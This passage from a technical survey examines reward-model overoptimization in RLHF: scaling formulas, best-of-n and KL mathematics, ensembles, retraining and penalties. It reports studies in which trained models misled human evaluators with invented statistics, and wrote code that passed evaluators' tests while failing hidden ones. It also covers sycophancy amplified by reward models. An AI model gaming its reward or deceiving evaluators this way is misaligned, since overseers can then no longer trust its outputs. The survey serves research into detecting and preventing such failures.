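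Bai and colleagues found that fresh labels helped. They compared two training runs with equal amounts of data, one using their original comparisons and the other mixing these with comparisons of responses from newer, more optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This supports the argument that developers can keep correcting a reward model as the policy changes, but doesn't show how long such corrections would keep working. Newer responses were also harder for reward models to judge, with accuracy of 74% on the original comparisons and 67% on those from the most recent policies.

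### When people approve of wrong answers

Human ratings are a better standard than a gold model only if people can recognize a good response. Labellers in an earlier summarization project had favoured summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers closely and reached 77% agreement between labellers and researchers. Even so, the labellers agreed with each other about 71% of the time on pairs of summaries from the model before reinforcement learning, and only about 60% of the time, with a wide margin of error, on pairs from the model after it. The later pairs may have been closer in quality, but either way human judgement was noisier on summaries from the optimized model.

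Averaging many ratings reduces random noise but doesn't remove consistent mistakes. Bai and colleagues had their reward models compare two answers to a question about US presidential elections. One admitted ignorance, while the other was fluent and detailed but gave the wrong number of electors and the wrong number needed to win. The reward models scored the fluent answer much higher. Researchers had written that answer by hand, and it was unlike the training data. The experiment left open whether a policy could learn to mislead people in the same way.

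In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used questions about long passages and programming problems with large sets of tests, because they could check the answers independently of the human evaluators. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with PPO, then gave evaluators three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes for each program. Evaluators could read the passage, write their own tests and run the code, and they earned more for correct judgements.

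Evaluators approved more outputs after training, but the outputs were correct barely more often than before. The false positive rate below is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
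| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

With the task-specific reward model, the share of answers that evaluators misjudged rose from 43% to 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

The trained models defended wrong answers with invented statistics, selective quotation and arguments that no longer contradicted themselves. Their faulty programs were more tangled, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the programs often passed. One such program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but evaluators could easily find its mistake.

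As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models to maximize actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled evaluators far less often. This suggests the cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The time limits probably made the effect larger. Three minutes is little time to check passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, and the correct answers came from people who had no time limit, so careful readers can catch at least some of these errors. But large-scale labelling is often hurried too, and labellers can only mark down an exploit if they have time to find it. The programming reward was also artificial. The researchers rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs in roughly that way.

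In April 2025, user approval misled OpenAI about an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The update did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. Its account includes no measurements of quality at different amounts of optimization, so outsiders cannot tell whether the decline was gradual.

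### Errors shared by the proxy and the gold score

As Gao and colleagues warned, flaws that a gold score shares with the proxy make the measured curve look better than the true one. The size of the distortion depends on how quickly the policy comes to exploit them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that true quality under best-of-n follows

true quality = d(1 − 0.25d)

This curve peaks at d = 2, with a gain of 1.0, and returns to zero at d = 4. If the shared error adds a steady 0.2d to the gold score, the measured curve becomes d(1.2 − 0.25d). The peak moves from d = 2 (about 150 samples) to d = 2.4 (about 860 samples), where the measured gain is 1.44. A developer who stopped there would overestimate the gain by half but lose only 4% of the gain available at the true peak.

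A shared error that grows faster is much more dangerous. If it adds 0.2d², the measured curve is d(1 − 0.05d), which has the same smooth form but doesn't peak until d = 10. The true gain falls to zero at d = 4, so by the measured peak the policy is far worse than when it started. The formula would still fit the measured points perfectly, so checking the fit wouldn't reveal the problem.

Errors shared by the gold score and the proxy can hide a decline but can't easily create one, because the gold score falls only when it diverges from the proxy. The downturns researchers have measured are therefore probably real, but the true peak may come earlier than the curves show.

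The risk that the proxy and the judge share the same errors is high in the 2022 experiments, where the proxies were trained on the gold model's own labels. Bai and colleagues trained their two reward models on separate halves of their data, but both halves came from the same pool of crowdworkers, and the team warns that the two models may fail in the same ways. GPT-4 was not trained on the comparisons that Rafailov and colleagues used, but it could still favour the same styles as the labellers. Wahi notes that a whole panel of AI judges may favour long answers or familiar phrasing, so adding more judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Wen and colleagues avoided this dependence by checking answers against a separate standard of correctness, which is possible only for tasks that have one.

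## Can the decline be predicted and prevented in practice?

After an experiment with a gold model, researchers can find the peak on the gold reward curve. In ordinary training, the developer sees only the proxy reward and the KL divergence, which both usually keep rising after the peak.

### Finding the peak without the gold reward

Developers can estimate the missing curve by asking people to compare responses from successive saved copies of the policy. Near the peak, the differences between copies are small, so finding them takes many judgements. Detecting a three-point difference in win rate between two copies with reasonable confidence takes about 2,200 judgements of each, but missing a difference that small does little harm.

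A cheaper option is a second reward model that isn't used in training, like the one Bai and colleagues trained on half of their comparisons. If its score stops following the training reward, the policy is probably exploiting a quirk of the first model. Disagreement within a group of reward models gives a similar warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tracked the variance among five reward models while a policy trained on their average score. The variance almost tripled, which a developer could have noticed without any gold reward. But growing disagreement shows only that the policy is producing outputs that the reward models' training data didn't cover well, and the true quality of those outputs may still be rising.

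A developer can also measure true quality at a few early points, fit the 2022 formula to them and extrapolate. This works only if the rest of the curve follows the same formula.

### Is there only one peak?

The decline is much easier to predict and prevent if the true reward has a single peak, because a developer who sees a decline then knows that the best point has passed. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, present a theorem that the true reward has a single peak under best-of-n and some related methods.

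Let u again be a response's percentile by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let g(u) be the average gold reward at that percentile. Best-of-n weights each percentile by n·u^(n−1), so the average gold reward is

G(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

According to the theorem, G(n) either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. The main condition is that when optimization increases, the ratio of new to old probability must rise steadily with the proxy score. Best-of-n meets this condition. For example, going from 10 samples to 20 multiplies the probability at u by 2u¹⁰, which grows with u. The gold reward only has to stay within fixed bounds.

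The theorem doesn't make a decline inevitable, although the paper calls this result the "inevitability of reward hacking". The theorem also allows steady improvement, steady decline, and a fall followed by a rise.

As printed, the theorem is also too broad. Suppose the gold reward is 0 for the lowest tenth of responses by proxy score, 1 from there to the 70th percentile, 0.5 up to the 97th, and 1.5 for the top 3%. These values are bounded, and the formula for G(n) gives:

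| n | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 1.28 |

The gold reward rises, falls and rises again. A developer who trusted the theorem would stop at two samples and miss nearly all the gain. The proof misapplies a classical result about how often a weighted average can change sign. That result applies to a fixed function of u, but the function in the proof changes with n.

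A narrower version does hold: if g(u) turns at most once, so does G(n). In that case g(u) crosses any given level at most twice, and averaging with best-of-n weights can't add crossings. A curve with two turning points would cross some level three times, so G(n) can't have two. The condition on g(u) is plausible for an average over many prompts when the proxy is sound over most of its range and overrates only the top. For single prompts it can easily fail, as the riddle in the 2022 paper suggests.

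The corrected theorem still assumes that g(u) stays fixed, which is true when a policy keeps producing the same responses and only the selection gets stricter. Reinforcement learning changes the responses, so a real training run can have several peaks. Even if there is only one peak, the decline after it may be very large.

### Tuning the amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify a tuning method called HedgeTune. It starts from a sample of responses that have both proxy and gold scores, ranks them by proxy score to estimate g(u), and solves for the n at which further selection brings no gain:

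∫₀¹ g(u) · (1 + n log u) · u^(n−1) du = 0

The factor 1 + n log u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 10 the boundary is roughly the 90th percentile, so a slight increase in n moves probability from responses below that point to those above it. At the peak, the gold reward lost below the boundary equals the gold reward gained above it.

In the paper's toy example, g(u) is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), scaled to have a maximum of 1. It reaches that maximum at the 92nd percentile and falls to 0 at the top. The average gold reward rises from 0.19 with one sample to a peak of 0.68 with 12 or 13, which HedgeTune finds, then falls back to 0.19 with 156.

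The method can also tune a softer version of best-of-n, which draws n responses and picks one with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). When λ is zero the proxy has no influence, and when λ is very large the result is ordinary best-of-n. The one-peak theorem doesn't cover this version, and Khalaf and colleagues report that tuning it is numerically harder.

One experiment used 60,000 generated summaries of a single Reddit post and a proxy that ranked the best ones in reverse order and the rest correctly. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, the tuned soft version of best-of-n picked a summary that beat a random one by a set margin about 10% more often than ordinary best-of-n did, from around 50 samples onward. Other tests used proxies trained on a gold model's labels, with 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the gold reward peaked and then fell, tuning kept it at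 the peak. Some proxies conflicted with the gold model from the start, and for these the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

HedgeTune needs gold scores once, for calibration. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an AI judge or from a reward model too expensive for routine use. HedgeTune then finds where those scores peak, which can be later than the true peak if the judge or reward model shares errors with the proxy. A developer with such scores could also try several values of n, and Khalaf and colleagues note that this finds a good setting too.

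### Ensembles of reward models

Unlike tuning, an ensemble is meant to improve the proxy itself, by combining several reward models in the hope that they won't all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The following table uses invented scores and a penalty of half the variance.

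| Response | Five scores | Average | Lowest | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Exploit that fools all five | 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 3.00 |

Averaging the reward models' scores lets one model's mistakenly high score determine the outcome. Both cautious rules reject an output that only one model overrates, but no rule rejects an output that every model overrates.

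The experiments copied the 2022 design with open models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold model had 7 billion, and the proxies in the main tests had 44 million. In half of the tests, Coste and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 25% of the comparisons, because human labellers disagree with each other at about that rate.

With best-of-n up to 12,500 samples (8.4 nats), neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging did lead to it with the wrong labels. Compared with a typical single reward model, the ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and by 70–75% when some were wrong. Stopping early could not have achieved this, because it can only preserve the peak that a single model reaches.

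With PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. Combining them with a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without a noticeable loss in performance. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization took a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less. Gao and colleagues had found that the penalty works like early stopping, so the combination may have succeeded partly because the penalized policies were never optimized far enough to decline.

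Ensembles still helped when the proxies had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy. Four or five models were enough, and more would probably have added little.

The five models were too alike, which is a weakness. They started from the same pretrained network, learned from the same comparisons, and differed only in the random initialization of their final layer and the order of the data. An ensemble like this can expose errors that depend on chance, but not errors that come from the shared data or network. The artificial label noise also favoured the method, because random mislabelling made the models disagree more from the start, and the variance penalty relies on disagreement. Human errors are often consistent. If labellers regularly prefer confident wrong answers, all five models will learn to prefer them, and the variance will stay low.

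### Retraining the reward model

New labels can correct errors that every existing reward model shares, if the labellers recognize them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). In each round, the current policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs. They trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO.

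With the first reward model, the gold reward dropped below its starting level beyond about 200 nats of KL. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. Training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. That meant four times as much data by the end, which would have helped by itself. But reward models trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also improved a lot, so fresh labels mattered too.

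Most of the gain came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. The average proxy and gold rewards moved closer together with each round, but their distributions still diverged at high KL. The average can therefore look good even as the proxy becomes less accurate on the highest-scoring responses.

The results agree only in part with Gao and colleagues' retraining formula, in which k rounds over a fixed distance d add βd log k to the gold reward. The second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd, so the formula predicts diminishing returns. But it describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended, and in Wolf and colleagues' experiments this was the worst approach. Policies trained this way overoptimized again in the second round and never recovered, and their average gold reward didn't exceed zero in the third or fourth.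 Their responses had also become less varied, which left later training with less variety to learn from.

The formula's more hopeful prediction, that four rounds could bring four times the gain, assumes that each round stops at its own peak. Wolf and colleagues ran every round for the same number of steps, well past the peak in the first, so this result doesn't refute the prediction. They also tried starting each round from a blend of the previous round's starting and final policies. With this method, performance improved steadily on average, but the runs that had overoptimized most did not recover. So a developer who retrains the reward model should also either restart the policy or stop each round early, which requires an estimate of the peak.

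The fourth-round results support the forum argument that regular relabelling keeps proxy failure under control. However, the initial reward model was weak, with 70 million parameters and 1,000 comparisons, so it had plenty of room to improve.

### A different penalty for moving away

The usual KL penalty did little in the 2022 experiments. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue that a different penalty works better, and derive it from a definition of reward hacking. They count a reward as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, such as the policy before reinforcement learning. They define reward hacking as optimizing the proxy in a way that leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. By this definition, a policy that is past its peak true reward but still better than the base policy has not hacked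 its reward.

In Wahi's five-output example, proxy A overrates two rare outputs. Its correlation with the true reward is 0.93, yet heavy optimization against it does harm, so a high correlation on the base policy's samples doesn't make a proxy safe. Proxy B, which overrates the most common output, has a correlation of −0.43 and so doesn't count as a proxy under the definition.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that optimizing the proxy minus a suitable penalty guarantees a minimum improvement in the true reward, and that a better-correlated proxy needs a smaller penalty. A short calculation shows why a bound of this kind exists. Measure both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let r be the correlation. The part of the true reward that the proxy doesn't explain then has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can lower the average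 of that part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. KL averages the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, while chi-squared averages the ratio itself and subtracts one. If training raises the probability of an exploit from 0.001% to 1%, this adds only 0.07 to the KL divergence but 10 to the chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared penalty therefore increases far more when a policy concentrates on something that used to be rare.

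Laidlaw and colleagues also change what the penalty compares. The usual penalty compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation, while theirs compares how often the policies reach each situation and take each action there. The difference matters for systems that act over many steps, where one small change in action can lead to entirely new situations. When a whole chatbot response counts as a single action, the policy doesn't influence which prompts arrive, so the two comparisons are equivalent and only the switch to chi-squared matters.

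The researchers tested the penalties on traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-glucose regulation and reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was low total commuting time. Penalties based on the situations a policy reaches gave a higher true reward than penalties based on its actions in all four settings. In some settings, the researchers struggled to find a strength for the action-based penalty that prevented hacking and still allowed much improvement. Chi-squared penalties tended to be less sensitive to the chosen strength than KL penalties and often gave a higher true reward.

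### Tests against an optimizer that adapts

These remedies change the curve in different ways, and most of the tests let the policy learn against the remedy itself.

| Remedy | Effect on the gold reward | Did the policy train against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning n or λ | Stops at or near the existing peak | No, these methods only select among responses |
| Cautious ensemble | Best-of-n: higher, with no fall up to 8.4 nats. PPO: a gentler fall, and none with a small KL penalty | Yes, with PPO, against a fixed ensemble |
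| Retraining with restarts | Higher, with a gentler fall | Yes, against a new reward model each round |
| Chi-squared penalty on situations and actions | Limits movement toward rare behaviour and allows more improvement than the usual penalty | Yes, in all four settings |

Training a policy against a remedy is a real test, since reinforcement learning will reinforce any behavior the policy happens to find that exploits a weakness. A stronger test would be to search deliberately, as a security researcher would, for responses that all five members of an ensemble overrate. The policies trained by Coste et al. and Wolf et al. were also small, and they learned about their reward models only through the scores they received.

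The labels in the retraining experiment also could not be wrong, because the gold model's score defined quality. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Human labels could introduce such blind spots. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study approved more wrong answers after the policy had trained, and a reward model retrained on such approvals would learn to reward the same answers.

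## Why does the average score change gradually?

Every overoptimization curve plots an average score across responses. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning both shift probability from some responses to others, which tends to move the average gradually even if the proxy fails abruptly on individual responses. Part of the smoothness would therefore appear with any proxy, and only the rest is evidence about how proxies break.

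### Best-of-n is smooth for any proxy

If g(u) is again the average gold reward at proxy percentile u, the average under best-of-n is

G(n) = ∫₀¹ g(u) · n·u^(n−1) du

Here n appears only in the weights, which change gradually as n grows. G is therefore smooth in n whatever the shape of g, even if g drops from the best possible reward to the worst at the 99.9th percentile.

G can also change only so fast as n grows. Drawing 2n responses and keeping the best is the same as running best-of-n twice and keeping the better winner, so each doubling of n has the same effect as going from one sample to two. In *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh (2024) calculates how far best-of-n can move a policy by several measures, including total variation distance, which is the largest change in probability that any set of responses can undergo. For two samples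 it is at most 1/4. So whatever the proxy's flaws, doubling the number of samples can change the average gold reward by at most a quarter of the gap between the best and worst possible rewards. A tenfold increase can change it by at most about 70% of the gap.

The guarantee is weaker when the score is plotted against d, the usual horizontal axis. Going from 10 samples to 20 increases d by 0.25, but going from 10,000 to 20,000 increases it by only 0.12, so the same drop over a doubling looks about twice as steep at the far end of the curve.

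### A hidden exploit

An invented example shows how an abrupt failure can produce a gradual curve. Suppose that one response in 1,000 contains an exploit that the proxy ranks above everything else. Best-of-n returns the exploit whenever at least one of the n responses contains it, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999ⁿ

Suppose also that the exploit has a gold reward of −2. The proxy scores of the other responses follow a standard normal distribution, and each extra point of proxy reward comes with half a point of gold reward on average.

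| n | d | How often the exploit wins | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 1.0% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 1.9 | 9.5% | 0.9 |
| 300 | 2.2 | 26% | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 3,000 | 2.6 | 95% | −1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.9 | over 99.9% | −2.0 |

The average rises and falls like a measured overoptimization curve, although no individual response gets gradually worse. Each output is either an ordinary answer or the exploit, and only the mix changes. At n = 100, the average still looks close to its best, but a developer who read twenty outputs would usually find the exploit among them.

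This curve falls more steeply than the best-of-n formula from the 2022 experiments. With the same peak, the formula would still give a gold reward of about 0.6 at n = 10,000. A single exploit that was equally rare on every prompt would therefore not explain the 2022 results.

### Exploits that are rarer on some prompts than on others

Exploits are unlikely to be equally rare on every prompt. Suppose instead that each prompt has one exploit, and that its frequency ranges from one response in ten on some prompts to one in a million on others. Let the frequencies be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range covers a fifth of the prompts. Averaged across prompts, the exploit then wins 7% of the time at n = 10, 25% at n = 100, 45% at n = 1,000, 65% at n = 10,000 and 84% at n = 100,000.

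Each tenfold increase in n now adds about 20 percentage points, whereas the increase from 100 to 1,000 in the first example added more than 50. The switch to the exploit is as abrupt as before on any one prompt, but it happens at a different n for each prompt, so the average score declines gradually over several powers of ten.

The stretched decline also has a familiar form. The exploits' share grows in proportion to log n, apart from a constant, and so does KL. If each exploit costs the same amount of gold reward compared with the answer it replaces, the total damage is roughly a straight line in KL, which means that it grows with d². If selection among ordinary answers also adds a gain proportional to d, the result is close to

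R = αd − βd²

This is the 2022 formula for best-of-n, even though the proxy in this calculation fails abruptly on every prompt. The calculation doesn't show that the 2022 proxies failed this way, since a proxy that increasingly overrated long answers could produce the same curve. But the riddle in the 2022 paper shows that the score on a single prompt can change abruptly.

An average can also hide scores that move in opposite directions on different prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied questions in which the user states a false belief. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the endorsements had the higher average score.

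The researchers then ran best-of-n on responses from a model that had not yet had preference training. As n grew, the winning response endorsed the user's mistake more often on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others. If these changes nearly cancelled out, a single curve for all the questions would look flat even as the system became more misleading on a third of them.

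### Reinforcement learning and the covariance rule

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar built-in smoothness, at least in an idealized form. As in the algebra behind direct alignment, the best policy under the penalty is proportional to π₀·e^(λr), where π₀ is the starting policy and r is a response's proxy reward. Here λ is one divided by the penalty coefficient, so a larger λ means stronger optimization. Let g(y) now be the gold reward of a single response, and write E₀ for an average under the starting policy and E_λ for an average under the optimized one. Then

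E_λ[g] = E₀[g·e^(λr)] / E₀[e^(λr)]

Differentiating this with the quotient rule gives the slope of the gold reward:

slope = E_λ[g·r] − E_λ[g] × E_λ[r]

The right-hand side is the covariance of gold and proxy reward under the current policy. It is positive when the policy's responses with higher proxy scores also tend to have higher gold scores. The gold reward rises while this covariance is positive and peaks when it reaches zero. The slope of the proxy reward is its covariance with itself, which is its variance. Variance is never negative, so the proxy reward doesn't fall.

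Dividing the first slope by the second gives the gold reward gained per point of proxy reward. This ratio is the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of gold score against proxy score for the current policy's responses. A developer with gold scores for a few hundred of these responses could therefore estimate, without training another policy, whether further optimization would help. Khalaf and colleagues use nearly the same condition to tune the soft version of best-of-n, but with the proxy percentile in place of the proxy score.

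Shapira and colleagues also give exact formulas for the total change since the start of optimization. For exponential reweighting, the change in average gold reward is

Cov₀(g, e^(λr)) / E₀[e^(λr)]

and for best-of-n it is n × Cov₀(g, u^(n−1)). Both covariances are taken under the starting policy, so in principle a developer could calculate the whole curve before optimizing anything. In practice the calculation needs a sample that contains the exploits, and a thousand responses will usually contain none that occur once in a million.

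Early measurements can even point in the wrong direction. Shapira and colleagues note that a few rare responses with very high proxy rewards can reverse the effect of optimization as it gets stronger. For example, with invented numbers, suppose that every response that corrects the user has a proxy reward of 0. Among the responses that endorse the mistake, 99% have a reward of −1 and 1% have a reward of 5. The endorsements average −0.94, so light optimization makes them less common. Relative to a correction, the average weight of an endorsement is

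0.99·e^(−λ) + 0.01·e^(5λ)

The odds of an endorsement, relative to their starting value, fall to 0.72 at λ = 0.5, return to 1 at about λ = 0.8 and reach 18 at λ = 1.5. If half of the responses were endorsements at the start, about 95% are at λ = 1.5. A developer who had measured only up to λ = 0.4 would have seen sycophancy decline the whole way.

A curve can be smooth in λ and still change very quickly. If the exploit that appears in one response in 1,000 has a proxy reward 5 points above that of every other response, its share of outputs rises from 10% to 90% as λ goes from 0.94 to 1.82. If its lead is 50 points, the same rise happens between 0.094 and 0.182, and a developer trying a few penalty strengths would see it as a jump.

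However, the two cases look identical when plotted against KL. When all other responses are tied, KL depends only on the exploit's share. It is 0.4 nats at a share of 10%, 2.8 nats at 50% and 5.9 nats at 90%. A training run could go from 0.4 to 5.9 nats in a few updates, and a plot of gold reward against d would still show a gradual decline, though with few measurements along it. To find out whether a failure was sudden in time, a developer also has to plot gold reward against training steps.

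All of this describes the ideal optimum at each value of λ. PPO only approximates that optimum, and Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a penalty, so real runs can take other paths. Shapira and colleagues mention that limited model capacity and computing power may also make trained policies depart from the paper's predictions.

### A ceiling on the gain

Mathematics also partly explains the rising part of a curve, because a given KL divergence K limits how much any policy can improve.

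Let X be the difference between a response's reward and the starting policy's average, and suppose that X has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, E₀[e^(tX)] ≤ e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. KL divergence is never negative, and this includes the divergence from any policy π to the reweighted policy proportional to π₀·e^(tX). Writing out that fact gives

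t × (average gain of π) ≤ K + log E₀[e^(tX)]

and therefore

average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This is true for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it gives

average gain ≤ σ√(2K)

Since K is d², the ceiling is a straight line in d with a slope of about 1.4σ. Mroueh points out that the ceiling depends only on the tails of the reward under the starting policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. Only rewards with heavier tails can. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) derive the same square-root limit for soft best-of-n in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*.

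Best-of-n comes close to the ceiling when the proxy is perfect and rewards are normally distributed. The best of 1,000 responses is then 3.24 standard deviations above average, and the ceiling is 3.44. This helps to explain why proxy reward, which the optimizer maximizes directly, rises almost linearly with d.

The same derivation applied to −X shows that if the lower tail is also light, the gold reward can't fall more than σ√(2K) below its starting value. The 2022 formula for best-of-n must therefore fail at large enough d, because its d² term outgrows this limit, which is linear in d. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, measured in standard deviations, the formula would break the limit beyond d ≈ 12, or about 146 nats, which no best-of-n experiment could reach.

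But a ceiling doesn't determine the curve's shape, since the gold reward could level off, decline slowly or collapse beneath it. Mroueh shows that a proxy's overestimates reduce the gold reward's improvement. This is a reason for the gold reward to lag behind the proxy reward, but it doesn't by itself explain a decline.

### How the ceiling depends on data

The optimizer can reach the ceiling only if the proxy correctly identifies the best responses. Aouad and colleagues worked out how much M comparisons can contribute to that. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward, and a fraction p of all responses is suitable for a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. Even a policy that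 always picked the best of the 2pM would be limited by how good the best of that many random draws can be. Together with the KL ceiling, this gives

average gain ≤ σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The researchers also prove that a well-designed set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of this bound. They take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair, which produces a full ranking from at most M comparisons. A policy that selects from this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the bound when K and M are large. They advise letting the KL budget grow with log M, because a smaller budget would waste some of the comparisons' information and a larger one would risk overoptimization.

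However, the model doesn't produce overoptimization. The proxy in the proof is the best possible estimate of the gold reward given the data, so for any policy the two rewards are equal on average, and a larger KL budget can't make the gold reward fall. The theory explains why gains level off when data run out, but not why optimizing a real proxy, which can be confidently wrong about responses outside its data, lowers the gold reward.

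Aouad and colleagues tested the data side of the rule in experiments published in September 2026. A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled the comparisons, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. The number of comparisons ranged from 600 to 300,000. For each of 128 test prompts the team drew 8,192 responses, and for each proxy they recorded the highest average gold reward at any n. They then fitted several formulas to these peaks. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, the results were:

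| Quantity that the peak is assumed to follow | R² (1 is a perfect fit) |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It hardly separates √log M from log M for this proxy, because between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the range of the data, √log M is so close to a straight line in log M that the two never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better. For the two larger proxies with clean labels, √log M fit significantly better.

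If the gain were proportional to √log M, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by only 40%. But the larger datasets also covered more prompts, and some of the improvement may come from that variety. Each training prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000.

The rule seems to hold even when its assumptions are not met. The team plotted the gold scores for four prompts, and none of the distributions was normal. All four had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones.

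These fits cover only the height of the peak, so they can't show whether the decline after it is gradual. Aouad and colleagues also left training policies to future work. In place of reinforcement learning, they gave exponential weights to the same 8,192 responses that best-of-n chooses from. Neither method can return a response from outside that pool, so the agreement between the two methods is weak evidence about stronger optimizers. An exploit that occurs once in a million responses would be missing from more than 99% of such pools.

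### What no theorem guarantees

Two of the 2022 findings don't follow from the mathematics alone, which holds for any proxy. One is that Gao and colleagues predicted the best-of-n results from 1,000 samples to 60,000 in advance. For a sixtyfold increase, the total variation limit allows the average gold reward to change by up to 92% of the gap between the best and worst possible rewards, so smoothness in n would have allowed almost any outcome. Their formula predicted one specific curve, and the new data followed it.

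The prediction's success rules out some hidden exploits. Suppose that on most prompts, one response in 20,000 had contained an exploit that the proxy ranked first but that had a very low gold reward. Such a response would have been selected about 5% of the time at n = 1,000 and 95% at n = 60,000, and the curve would have dropped far below the prediction. An exploit found in one response in a million would have been selected only about 6% of the time even at n = 60,000, so the experiment could easily have missed it.

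The coefficients α and β also changed steadily with the size of the proxy. Each proxy ranks responses differently and so has its own g(u). The integral makes each proxy's curve smooth, but it doesn't relate one proxy's curve to another's. A proxy with 300 million parameters could have had a flaw that neither smaller nor larger ones shared, and its coefficients would then have departed from the trend. The steady trend across a thousandfold range of sizes is evidence that these reward models became steadily more robust with size, and it supports the manageable reading as far as the choice of proxy is concerned.

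The integral and the covariance rule both describe one starting policy under increasing optimization pressure, set by n or λ. When researchers compare separately trained agents of increasing ability, each agent is a different policy, and neither result relates one agent's score to the next. The average gold reward can therefore drop suddenly between two agents if the more capable one regularly produces an exploit that the weaker one never does.

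## When does theory predict collapse instead of gradual decline?

How far the true reward can fall depends on the proxy's errors and on what the optimizer can reach. Theoretical models range from one in which the true reward never declines to one in which a sufficiently capable optimizer does worse than an untrained one. A large loss can still be gradual, since one of the models gives a smooth curve with no limit on the loss.

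### Normal error

In the simplest case of regressional Goodhart, the proxy reward is U = V + Z, where the true reward V and the error Z are independent and normally distributed with an average of zero. As Gao and colleagues calculated, the share of the proxy gain that is real is

k = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(Z))

The covariance of V − kU with U is Var(V) − k(Var(V) + Var(Z)), which is zero. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so V − kU averages zero at every proxy score. Responses with proxy score U therefore have an average true reward of kU.

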